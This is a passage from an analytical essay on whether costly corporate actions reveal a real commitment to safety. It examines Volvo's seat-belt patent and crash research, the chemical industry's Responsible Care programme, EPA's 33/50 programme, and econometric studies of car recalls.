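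The usual explanation of Volvo's motive is also recent. According to a widely shared quotation, Volvo decided that the belt had "more value as a free life saving tool than something to profit from." Truth or Fiction traced these words to a 2013 retrospective by the British car dealer Arnold Clark, now online as *Why Volvo gave away the patent for their most important invention* (2024). No Volvo executive is known to have said them in 1959. Truth or Fiction describes the release of the patent as well documented, but the accounts it cites for the release were all published in 2009 or later.

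Volvo probably let competitors use the belt without paying, since they copied it and none of these accounts mentions a royalty or a lawsuit. The timing, terms and motive of that decision are much less certain.

### What Volvo gave up

The gross cost of opening the patent is the royalties Volvo could have collected, which would have been small for several years. The American carmaker Nash offered lap belts on its 1949 models and gave up after a year, and few buyers wanted the optional belts that Ford and Chrysler announced in 1955. Belts were more popular in Sweden, where more than 60 percent of cars had some kind of belt in the front seats by 1962, but most were diagonal belts, and three-point belts were found almost only in Volvos. The belt maker Klippan sold a different three-point design, with the buckle on a short strap, before it adopted Volvo's version in 1964.

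Legislation created most of the later demand. Swedish rules of July 1966 effectively excluded Klippan's earlier design, and Sweden required three-point belts in front seats from the 1969 model year. An American rule on shoulder belts took effect in January 1968. Volvo's patent would have been most valuable in the following decade, when carmakers had to install similar belts.

Volvo might have struggled to enforce the patent, however. The Ottosson brothers, who founded Klippan, obtained a patent on a three-point belt in 1961. They lost it in 1965 after a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts earlier, according to Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*. Bohlin's design was more specific and might have survived a similar challenge, but a carmaker facing a large royalty bill would have had a strong reason to bring one. Charging others to use a belt design was normal practice,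 though, since the company that became Autoliv made Vattenfall's diagonal belt under licence.

If competitors had made ten million belts a year to Bohlin's design, a royalty of 25 cents a belt would have earned Volvo $2.5 million a year, and a royalty of 5 cents only $500,000. Both rates are guesses, and we don't know how many belts used the patented features, so no estimate of the income Volvo gave up is reliable.

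Opening the patent may also have helped Volvo. Bohlin wrote that the Swedish rules of 1966 adopted much of the company's thinking from 1959. Regulators would have been more reluctant to adopt it if every other carmaker had then had to pay Volvo. Once the rules were in place, competitors had to change their belts and Volvo did not. The patent release is therefore weak evidence that Volvo was careful, because a company that cared only about profit could also have wanted its design to become the standard.

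Fitting the belts was probably a larger commitment than the patent. Volvo made them standard in front seats in Scandinavia in 1959, ten years before Swedish law required it, and paid for them even in cars whose buyers disliked them. American buyers had to wait until 1963. Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, did expect some return. According to Volvo Cars, he saw the benefit of giving the company a distinct profile, and safety was the obvious choice. Bohlin instead stressed Engellau's personal belief in belts, and Vattenfall credits a surgeon, Stig Lindgren, with persuading him. But other carmakers had recently thought that belts would drive customers away, so a company with little concern for safety would have been less likely to take the risk. Fitting the belts is therefore better evidence of that concern than the patent is.

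### Volvo's later record on crashes

Volvo has investigated accidents involving its cars since 1958, and Bohlin estimated in 1981 that it had examined about 50,000. In 1967 he reported on more than 28,000 of these accidents and found that belts had reduced injuries by more than half at lower speeds and by about half at higher ones. According to Bohlin, the study helped keep the shoulder belt in the American rules and influenced Australia's decision to make drivers wear belts.

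Volvo also published later studies with less impressive results. With more complete records of minor injuries and a larger share of severe accidents, the estimated reduction in all injuries fell to 32 percent in 1973 and 24 percent in the mid-1970s. The reduction in serious and fatal injuries was 68 percent. Volvo could have kept quoting the 1967 results, so publishing the lower figures suggests that it wanted more than a good slogan.

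Volvo's own figures also suggest that its cars were safer than average. In 1979, about 9 people died in Swedish Volvos for every 100,000 on the road, compared with 19 for all cars. About 90 percent of Volvo's customers wore their belts, compared with 80 percent of people in the average car. If a belt halves the risk of death, this difference would reduce the rate only from 19 to about 17. Better design could explain the rest of the gap, but so could heavier or newer cars and more cautious drivers.

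Independent figures are favourable but less striking. American insurers' data for 2009 to 2012 show no driver deaths in the four-wheel-drive Volvo XC90, but eight models from other manufacturers also had none. A model with modest sales can have no deaths partly by luck.

Volvo later set a goal that by 2020 nobody would be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. Outsiders could not easily check whether it met the goal because, as Volvo Cars notes, nobody coordinates traffic-safety statistics worldwide. In 2019 the company acknowledged that technology alone would not achieve the goal. The next year it limited the top speed of its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), which Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* also describes as a way to start a conversation about speeding. The limit probably lost Volvo few sales, since hardly any roads outside Germany allow higher speeds.

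Also in 2019, Volvo Cars opened *The E.V.A initiative*, an online library of its safety research. The research was expensive, but publishing the collection cost little because most of the papers had already appeared at conferences or in journals. The library includes work on children's belts, women's neck injuries and crashes with large animals, and it continues until at least 2023.

### Why a brand might keep a company careful

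Volvo's record suggests that conduct can also be predicted from whether a company's customers pay for safety. Opening the patent and limiting top speed probably cost Volvo little, so a careless company could have done the same. Yet Volvo's work on crashes has been steadier than J&J's or Merck's conduct after much more expensive actions. If customers pay extra for a safe car, the company has a reason to keep making safe cars even if its managers don't care about safety for its own sake.

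Suppose a carmaker sells 700,000 cars a year and its reputation for safety adds $1,000 to the profit on each. The reputation is worth $700 million a year, or $7 billion in total at a 10 percent discount rate. Leaving a $100 precaution out of every car for one year would save $70 million. If customers would never trust the company again after finding out, the omission is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 1 percent. A reputation can therefore protect customers well from defects that crash tests, insurers or regulators are likely to find, but it gives them little protection from defects that will probably stay hidden.

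Customers can also reward a company for looking safe when it is not. In 1990 an American television advertisement showed a monster truck driving over a row of cars and crushing all but a Volvo. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo's roof and weakened the supports of the other cars. After the attorney general of Texas sued, Volvo withdrew the advertisement and paid $316,250 towards the cost of the investigation. The company said the reinforcement had protected the crew and allowed several takes, but this does not explain why the other cars were weakened. Volvo had also staged roll-over shows in the 1960s to persuade Swedes that seat belts worked. Volvo Cars admits that the car used in these shows was usually standard but "sometimes" reinforced.

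The advertisement is evidence that Volvo's reputation was valuable enough that someone would cheat for it. It is weaker evidence that the cars were unsafe, because a maker of strong cars can still fake a demonstration. Still, it is a reason to rely more on crash data and less on what the company stages or announces.

A safety brand also gives a company less reason to address dangers that its customers don't pay to avoid. In 1998 AB Volvo, which then owned Volvo's car business, was among seven makers of heavy diesel engines that settled with the US government for $83.4 million in civil penalties. The government alleged that the engines passed the official emissions test but released far more nitrogen oxides on the open road. Truck operators saved fuel, while other people breathed the exhaust. The case is weak evidence about Volvo's car engineers because it concerned trucks, but it shows that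 a corporation admired for protecting drivers could also be accused of evading a rule that protected everyone else. Volvo has done some safety work for people who aren't its customers, though, including studying crashes with cyclists and developing an airbag for pedestrians.

The car and truck businesses have had different owners since 1999, although both still use the name Volvo and tell the story of the belt as part of their history:

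| Period | Owner of the car business | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1999 | AB Volvo | Three-point belt, 1959; monster-truck advertisement, 1990; diesel settlement, 1998 |
| 1999–2010 | Ford | Goal of no deaths or serious injuries in new Volvos by 2020 |
| Since 2010 | Geely, a Chinese carmaker | Research library, 2019; speed limit and seat-belt recall, 2020 |

Volvo's seat belt recall covered about 2.1 million cars, some of them built while Ford owned the company. A steel cable connected to the front belts could weaken over time, though Volvo said it knew of no injuries. The defect was embarrassing for a company known for seat belts, but concealing it would have put the brand at far greater risk. We would therefore expect a recall from a company protecting its reputation as well as from one that cared about its customers.

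More recent events are less reassuring. In 2025 Volvo recalled hybrid and electric cars because a software fault could disable the brakes after a long descent. It also removed lidar, a laser sensor that detects obstacles, from the 2026 version of its EX90, citing the risk of depending on its supplier. When Volvo unveiled the car in 2022, it presented the sensor as standard equipment and estimated that such technology could reduce serious accidents by up to 20 percent. Customers could see that the sensor was gone but could not easily tell how much protection they had lost.

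Volvo's crash research has continued under three owners, so the convictions of one president or one engineer are unlikely to explain it. The brand may be one reason, since Ford and Geely both paid for it and would have lost money by ruining it. Volvo's accident investigators may also have preserved their standards by training their successors. If the brand is the main reason, Volvo's commitment to safety should weaken when buyers lose interest in safety or can no longer tell its cars from others, whereas if the investigators matter more, it should last until an owner cuts their budget.

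## Statistical studies of the chemical industry's voluntary programmes

The American chemical industry allows a better comparison than the cases of DuPont and Volvo, where nobody can say how the company would have behaved without its famous action. More than a hundred chemical companies joined a safety and pollution programme called Responsible Care, over a thousand did not, and the EPA collected figures on the toxic releases of both groups.

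Whether joining a programme changed companies' conduct is a separate question from whether members were more careful than non-members. Joining could have made companies more careful even if they remained less careful than those that never joined.

### What members promised

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989.

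*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the ten principles and six codes of the Responsible Care programme, containing more than 100 management practices. One principle was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials and the public. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company large enough to gain from joining even if others did nothing. Four months after the programme began, DuPont told EPA about PFOA in Lubeck's wells but left out its tap-water results.

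The codes prescribed actions but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices, so the gross cost of joining could be very large or close to nothing. Many companies also made no separate decision to join, because the association required all its members to adopt the programme and they already belonged for other reasons, such as lobbying.

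At first nobody outside the industry checked compliance. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

In 1992 campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested one of the easier promises, to make safety and environmental policies public. They telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants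 were able and willing to provide the information.

Spence's model gives little reason to expect such a programme to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A careless company could sign up and do nothing, which might cost it less than a careful company would spend keeping the promise.

### Who joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the EPA's public database of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally release. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

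In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that concentrated on chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and industry were also more likely to join. They may have wanted technical advice, or protection from critics and regulators.

The correlation King and Lenox report implies a modest difference, with members scoring on average a little over a quarter of a standard deviation worse than non-members. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 39 percent of members were cleaner than the typical non-member. An outsider who learned that a company was a member should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that it was cleaner than typical from 50 percent to about 39 percent. Members may have reported their releases more fully than non-members, in which case this adjustment would be too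 large.

### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox next compared how quickly companies' scores improved between 1990 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, about a tenth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes. But the two groups may have differed in ways not recorded in the data, so they also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company only with itself at other times. This removes the influence of any characteristic that stays the same.

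In the fixed-effects model, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The model estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during those years, because a company that belonged throughout has no period outside the programme for comparison. The estimated disadvantage for companies grew from 0.045 to 0.070, but its margin of error nearly tripled. For individual plants, the estimate fell from 0.021 to 0.009. The result is too uncertain to show that joining slowed a company's progress, and it does not support the claim that joining sped it up.

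Another of their comparisons still held after the correction. Total releases fell faster across the industry after 1990 than before, but non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. This comparison can include companies that were members throughout, since it measures how their progress changed once the programme began. Members may have relaxed their efforts, or the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have had fewer easy reductions left, as Monsanto may have had after meeting its own pledge on air emissions.

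Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox estimated plant sizes for earlier years partly from yearly changes in output, which companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Correcting for self-selection

Fixed effects cannot remove the bias that arises when a company joins because its circumstances are changing. Suppose a company expects its pollution to rise and joins to protect its reputation. When its pollution then rises, the programme appears to have caused the increase.

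Economists try to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other connection with the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, keeping the programme's promises will add less to Dow's costs, so it will be more likely to join. Joining brings all its plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

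Suppose two groups of Louisiana plants are similar, except that the first group's sister plants elsewhere face strong local pressure. In the first group, 60 percent of the plants belong to member companies and average pollution is 104 tonnes per plant. In the second, the figures are 20 percent and 100 tonnes. The difference of 40 percentage points in membership has produced a 4-tonne difference in pollution, so membership adds 10 tonnes (4 divided by 0.4) at a plant whose membership depends on its sister plants. The calculation fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana, because the sister plant would then affect pollution directly rather than through membership.

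In the 2013 version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method to 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. For the full sample, they used whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began and how many others in its industry had joined. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so the increase would offset roughly four years of reductions.

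The evidence that the programme failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that it raised pollution by that much. Companies that belonged to the association before 1989 may have had older or more complicated plants, which could affect pollution in ways the controls miss. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, put the average effect between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase, and neither version found a meaningful average reduction.

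### Accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reached a more favourable conclusion about serious accidents, meaning those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It covered 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies, which had 304 such accidents from 1988 to 2001.

The study's instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost. But the equipment that destroys or absorbs these gases does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from building up pressure, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

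By one estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second estimate from the same study, based on matching member plants with similar plants outside the programme, was only 0.66.

The larger estimate is hard to believe. It implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the 1.12 that non-members actually had. Member plants may well have done more dangerous work, but the difference is very large. The study also estimates that, without the programme, member plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants involving process safety or rules related to the codes. Those accidents are a subset of all serious accidents, so their rate cannot be higher than the total of 4.31. Both results were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard.

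The instrument also had a different relationship with membership in later data. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in an appendix to their work on accidents, found that companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members. They studied a different period and sample, so this does not refute the earlier result. But one can explain either pattern, since a company facing expensive controls might also be reluctant to take on further commitments.

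In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents from membership. The programme may have helped mainly in its early years, before other companies caught up. A 1992 federal process safety rule also applied to both members and non-members. The programme probably prevented some accidents in its first decade, but far fewer than the 69 percent figure suggests.

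### Why accidents might fall while pollution rose

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the difference comes from what each improvement is worth to the company. An explosion can destroy the company's equipment, injure its workers and raise its insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by focusing more on safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the plant. Many of the chemicals in the database were not otherwise regulated, so releasing less of them might earn the company nothing.

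Neither study tested this interpretation directly, but it is consistent with DuPont's different handling of CFCs and PFOA. It explains only why members would fail to cut pollution, not the increase that the 2013 study found. King and Lenox suggest that membership may protect a company from criticism and so allow it to make less effort, which could explain an increase. If the accident result is mostly an error in the model, there may be no contrast to explain.

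### Outside certification

The association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in 2002, and the requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. If cheating had been the programme's main weakness, certification should have improved members' conduct.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants belonging to 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. They measured how programme members' accidents changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-members over the same years to remove industry-wide trends. They found no significant effect of certification on accidents, including when they allowed for self-selection.

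Such a study could easily miss a real improvement, because serious accidents are rare. In the larger sample that Li and colleagues used for their draft, member plants had about 55 accidents in 16 years, or roughly 21 per six years. If certification had prevented a third of them, there would have been about 14 from 2005 to 2010, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Pollution is a better test because most plants release something every year. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data from 821 plants over the same period and also found no detectable average effect. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting pollution targets and still choose easy ones.

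King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a history of one industry, so it cannot separate the institute's influence from the regulator's. But the institute had much more power than the chemical industry's association, because its reports could lead to a shutdown.

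### What membership told outsiders

For an outsider deciding which companies to trust, the ordinary averages are more useful than the estimates of the programme's effect:

| Outcome | Members compared with non-members | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pollution, 1988–2001 | More per plant and per employee | 15.9% more |
| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 1988–2001 | 1.59, against 1.12 | 2.99 fewer, or 0.66 fewer by matching |
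| Serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 1995–2010 | 0.81, against 0.64 | No significant effect |

Even if the programme did prevent accidents, a member's plant was more likely to have one than a non-member's. The gap in the later period is small enough to be due to chance. Members' plants also employed more people, and a plant with 500 workers has more opportunities for an accident than one with 50. We therefore cannot tell from the averages whether an individual worker was safer at a member company.

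The industry's recent figures suggest that workers may be safer at member companies. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Metrics Illustrate Meaningful Industry Progress* (2024) claims that members are four times as safe for workers as manufacturing in general and three times as safe as the chemical business overall. (A headline on the council's website gives the first figure as five times.) If the comparison with the chemical business is accurate, membership is now a useful sign of worker safety. But the comparison relies on members' own reports and may reflect differences in the work they do. The council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) also reports a 6 percent cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but gives no figures for non-members.

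Investors apparently did not regard membership in Responsible Care as a mark of quality. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, using a sample of 735 companies. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value over five days, after allowing for market conditions. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible once the programme had begun.

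The recovery appeared mainly after accidents at member companies, which did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. But when an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares fared no better than non-members'. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours, local outreach and quick information after an accident reassured people. The association also spent millions on advertising. The timing fits their account, although other changes around 1990 could have contributed.

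The result helps explain why the programme could survive without making members cleaner. The programme protected the reputation of the whole industry, including non-members. If outsiders do not reward members more than other companies, even a careful company has little reason to join to improve its own reputation.

### EPA's 33/50 programme

EPA's 33/50 programme set numerical targets, unlike Responsible Care. It began in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies therefore got credit for reductions they had made before they could join. If a company released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 in 1991 and 50 in 1995, it met the 1995 target, but the programme could have influenced only 20 of the 50 tonnes the company cut.

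Researchers have disagreed about whether participation reduced pollution. An early evaluation by Khanna and Damon found that it did. Innes and Sam (2008) report that Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappears after accounting for the general decline in releases over time. Innes and Sam themselves concluded that participation lowered pollution.

Part of the disagreement concerns who counts as a participant. A company could sign up while only some of its plants took part. If three of its ten equally polluting plants each cut their releases by 20 percent and the other seven didn't change, the company's total would fall by only 6 percent. Bi and Khanna (2012) therefore used records of which plants took part, and concluded that the programme was effective. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also used plant records but found that participation did not cause the decline in releases. They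 studied only companies that had signed up, and found that these companies tended to enter their dirtier plants. Dirtier plants may have more room to improve with or without a programme, so the result depends heavily on which other plants they are compared with.

Innes and Sam also found that EPA inspected participants less often, which would have given companies a reason to join whether or not they cared about pollution. Fewer inspections may have been a reasonable trade for the public if releases really fell, but a company that cut its releases to avoid inspections might have done nothing about a chemical outside the list of 17.

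## Statistical studies of voluntary and forced recalls

A recall costs a company money immediately, whereas joining Responsible Care or 33/50 cost little at first. American carmakers have carried out thousands of recalls, some voluntarily and others because the regulator insisted, so researchers can compare what carmakers did after each kind.

### What followed each kind of recall

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared voluntary and forced recalls using every recall from 1966 to 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. They had reasons to expect that either kind might lead to more learning. Managers who choose to recall a car may be more committed to finding out what went wrong, while managers acting under orders may concentrate on defending themselves. But an order may also shock a complacent company into learning.

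One study measured carmakers' learning by how often they later had to make forced recalls. These fell more after voluntary recalls than after forced ones, partly because companies seem to have analysed the problem less deeply when the regulator forced them to act. The effect differed between carmakers with a wide range of cars and specialists.

A voluntary recall was therefore a more favorable sign of a company's later conduct than a forced one, whether because the company learned from it or because careful companies were the ones that volunteered. A fall in involuntary recalls is harder to interpret.

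Suppose a carmaker's models have ten safety defects a year. It recalls cars for six of them voluntarily, and the regulator forces it to act on the other four. If it starts acting on eight voluntarily, its involuntary recalls halve, although its cars are as defective as before. Owners still benefit, because they probably get their repairs sooner. But if the carmaker hides two of the four defects that the regulator used to catch, its involuntary recalls also halve, and owners are worse off. Involuntary recalls might also fall because the regulator looks less closely at a company that has recently acted voluntarily, as EPA did with participants in 33/50.

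The count also depends on how active the regulator is. NHTSA (2019) reports that the agency influenced 97 of 395 recalls in 1999 and 73 of 1,035 in 2018, including recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment. In *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, Rhee (2009) studied 1,853 recalls by 46 makes of car between 1975 and 1999. After allowing for other factors, he estimated that the rate of severe recalls was about 77 percent lower under the first President Bush than under President Clinton, with no significant difference in the overall recall rate. The regulator probably changed how it rated hazards or which ones it pursued, since cars are unlikely to have become that much safer for four years and then dangerous again.

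A rise in recalls can be a good sign. In Rhee's data, each additional recall in one year was associated with about 9 percent more recalls the next year, which he attributes to companies finding other faults once they start looking. He found no significant pattern for severe recalls. He compared makes with one another as well as over time, so the association may only reflect some makes consistently recalling more cars than others. In their 2024 review, Astvansh and colleagues list the opposite pattern, fewer recalls in the period after a recall, as a likely generalization from the marketing research.

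Rhee also interviewed twelve managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota. Those in research and quality control agreed that almost every carmaker had the money and skill to prevent recalls. A Toyota manager blamed recalls on carelessness or badly allocated resources. A Ford manager said the company took recall cases to court because it did not admit its mistakes, not because it couldn't fix them. If these managers were right, a company's record on defects is evidence of its priorities more than its ability, though engineers may overestimate what they can prevent.

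### Reliability and injuries

Measuring faults and injuries directly avoids much of the ambiguity of recall counts. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 car makes sold in the United States from 1995 to 2011. They asked whether a make improved more after recalling more cars relative to its previous year's sales, but did not separate voluntary recalls from forced ones.

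They measured reliability by the number of problems owners reported in the first 90 days. They counted only injuries from accidents they could attribute to vehicle faults. By studying changes from year to year, they removed the influence of any lasting difference between makes.

The table gives their estimates for an average brand when its recalls increase by one standard deviation, an increase equal to about four times the brand's annual sales.

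| Outcome | Estimated change | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 new cars, one year later | 0.6 fewer | 2% of a standard deviation |
| Injuries per million cars sold, two years later | 3.9 fewer | 5.5% of the average |
| Recalls per year, two years later | 0.27 fewer | 3.7% of the average |

Kalaignanam and colleagues also give larger estimates, including 2.8 fewer problems per 100 cars, but these apply to a brand that the public rated zero out of ten for quality. The smaller figures describe an ordinary brand better.

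The reliability scores covered all of a make's new models, including those it had not recalled, so the improvement is some evidence that companies looked for faults beyond the one that caused the recall. But the improvement was tiny, and owners' complaints in the first 90 days may have little to do with safety defects that take years to appear.

Only about a fifth of the fall in injuries came through better reliability. Much of the rest may have come from owners having dangerous cars repaired. Injuries are also likely to fall by chance after an unusually bad year. The study is good evidence that large recalls protect the public, but weak evidence that companies become more careful afterwards.

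Brands the public already rated highly showed no clear improvement in reliability after a recall, while poorly rated brands did improve. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a company from blame and so weakens its motive to change. Rhee, who studied recall counts, found that the number of severe recalls the next year was 15 to 20 percent higher for makes with a middling reputation than for makes whose reputation was considerably better or worse. The two results are hard to reconcile, partly because few recalls at a well-regarded company could mean safe cars or a reluctance to admit faults. In 1999 Lexus had the best reputation for quality in Rhee's sample and Hyundai the worst, yet they announced the same number of recalls.

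### Toys, medical devices and drugs

Companies in other industries also seem to recall less after they have experience with recalls. *Is Recalling Good?*, by Bapuji, Crossan and Hora, found this pattern among 192 companies that recalled toys between 1997 and 2007. For example, after Mattel recalled toys in 2007 for having too much lead in their paint, it began testing each batch of paint at three stages of production. According to Kalaignanam and colleagues, Thirumalai and Sinha (2011) reached a similar conclusion about medical devices.

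However, researchers cannot use toy recalls to compare voluntary and forced recalls, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission arranges recalls in cooperation with companies, and officials call all of them voluntary.

Drug recalls are hard to classify for a different reason. Astvansh and colleagues cite a study of drug recalls by Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) for the view that a recall is involuntary when managers lack discretion. A recall made at the FDA's request falls somewhere between voluntary and involuntary. Counting later recalls is also a better test of how a company handles occasional contaminated batches than of how it makes decisions like the Vioxx withdrawal, which it may face only once in a generation.

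### What moves managers to recall

News coverage makes carmakers more willing to recall cars. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi studied 22 manufacturers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. They counted a recall as voluntary only if NHTSA had not opened an investigation before the company acted. Ordinary usage is broader and, as Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* notes, also covers many recalls that an investigation prompted.

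Companies voluntarily recalled more cars when the media reported more on the safety of their cars. The effect was stronger when the reports were negative, but positive reports did not change it. It appeared only for severe defects, and companies whose cars the media rated highly responded less.

Recalls also generate news, so the researchers used instrumental variables, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did for Responsible Care, to estimate the effect of news on recalls. They found no such effect on involuntary recalls. If dangerous cars had simply been causing both more news and more recalls, involuntary recalls should have risen with coverage too.

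A voluntary recall during bad publicity is therefore weaker evidence of carefulness than one nobody demanded. In the earlier example, a costly action raised an observer's estimate of the chance that a company was careful from 30 to 63 percent. If bad publicity raises the careless companies' probability of acting from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the careful companies' probability unchanged, the estimate rises only to about 41 percent.

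Competition can encourage carmakers both to prevent defects and to conceal them. A sales manager at Buick told Rhee that a recall gives competitors "a golden chance to show off and advertise their technological superiority." Kalaignanam and colleagues cite a 1983 Wall Street Journal report that General Motors was trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that the loss of a rear wheel and axle wasn't dangerous.

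### How investors react

*Essays on Product Recalls, New Product Preannouncements, and Shareholder Value* (Yun, 2014) studied 185 car recalls between 1997 and 2002. Companies that began the recall themselves had worse share returns around the announcement than companies that were forced to recall, but better returns over the longer term. The short-term result is the opposite of what we would expect if companies recalled products to win investors' approval. *Corporate Motivations of Product Recall Strategy* (2014) notes earlier evidence that voluntary recalls bring no better share returns than involuntary ones. It suggests that investors find voluntary recalls harder to interpret because managers may have mixed motives for them.

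Investors may assume that a company would not volunteer for a recall unless it had found a serious problem. The timing of the news could also explain why share prices fall more on the day of a voluntary recall than on the day of a forced one. Suppose one company loses 2 percent of its value when the regulator opens an investigation and another 1 percent when it recalls the car. A second company, not under investigation, loses 2.5 percent when it announces a voluntary recall. Someone who looked only at the days of the recalls would conclude that investors had punished the second company more, although it lost less in total.

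Yun's long-term result also has more than one possible explanation. Investors may have overreacted at first, or may have come to value the companies' honesty. The companies that recalled products voluntarily may also have had better managers, who would have raised the share price anyway.

These results are evidence against the idea that carmakers recall cars voluntarily to win short-term approval from investors. If a voluntary recall barely raises the share price at first, or lowers it, a careless company has little reason to copy a careful one to please investors. But it may still recall a car to avoid lawsuits, a forced recall or worse publicity. Customers may also respond better than investors do, as they did after the Tylenol recall.

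*Hiding in the Herd*, by George Ball and his co-authors, found that 73 percent of car recalls came in clusters, according to the Kelley School of Business. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first. The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* reports that the first company to recall suffered a significant stock penalty and those that followed suffered a much smaller one. Ball concluded that carmakers, consciously or not, were delaying their announcements until they could hide them among other companies' recalls.

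Some clusters may have more innocent causes. Carmakers often share suppliers, and one company's recall may prompt another to check the same part. In August 2017, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall. Honda may have been waiting for another carmaker to go first, or Ford's announcement may have prompted it to check its own fuel tanks. But Chrysler recalled cars over an oil hose in the same few days, which is harder to explain as a response to Ford's defect. An outsider should therefore give more credit to a company that recalls first than to one that makes a similar recall a week later.

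## Company data on good works and violations

Companies also do good works that, unlike recalls, don't respond to a particular danger, such as recycling, funding pollution-prevention programmes, publishing environmental reports and signing public pledges. If careful companies do more of these than careless ones, outsiders should expect fewer violations from companies that do many. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of large American companies, mostly using ratings that agencies sell to ethical investors.

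### Good marks, bad marks and what followed

KLD Research & Analytics, one of the oldest rating agencies, rated each company on 14 yes-or-no environmental measures: seven "strengths", such as recycling or a strong pollution-prevention programme, and seven "concerns", such as large fines or heavy emissions. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared these ratings with official records of pollution, penalties and spills. It used data on roughly 350 companies a year from 1991 to 2003 and adjusted for size, industry and year.

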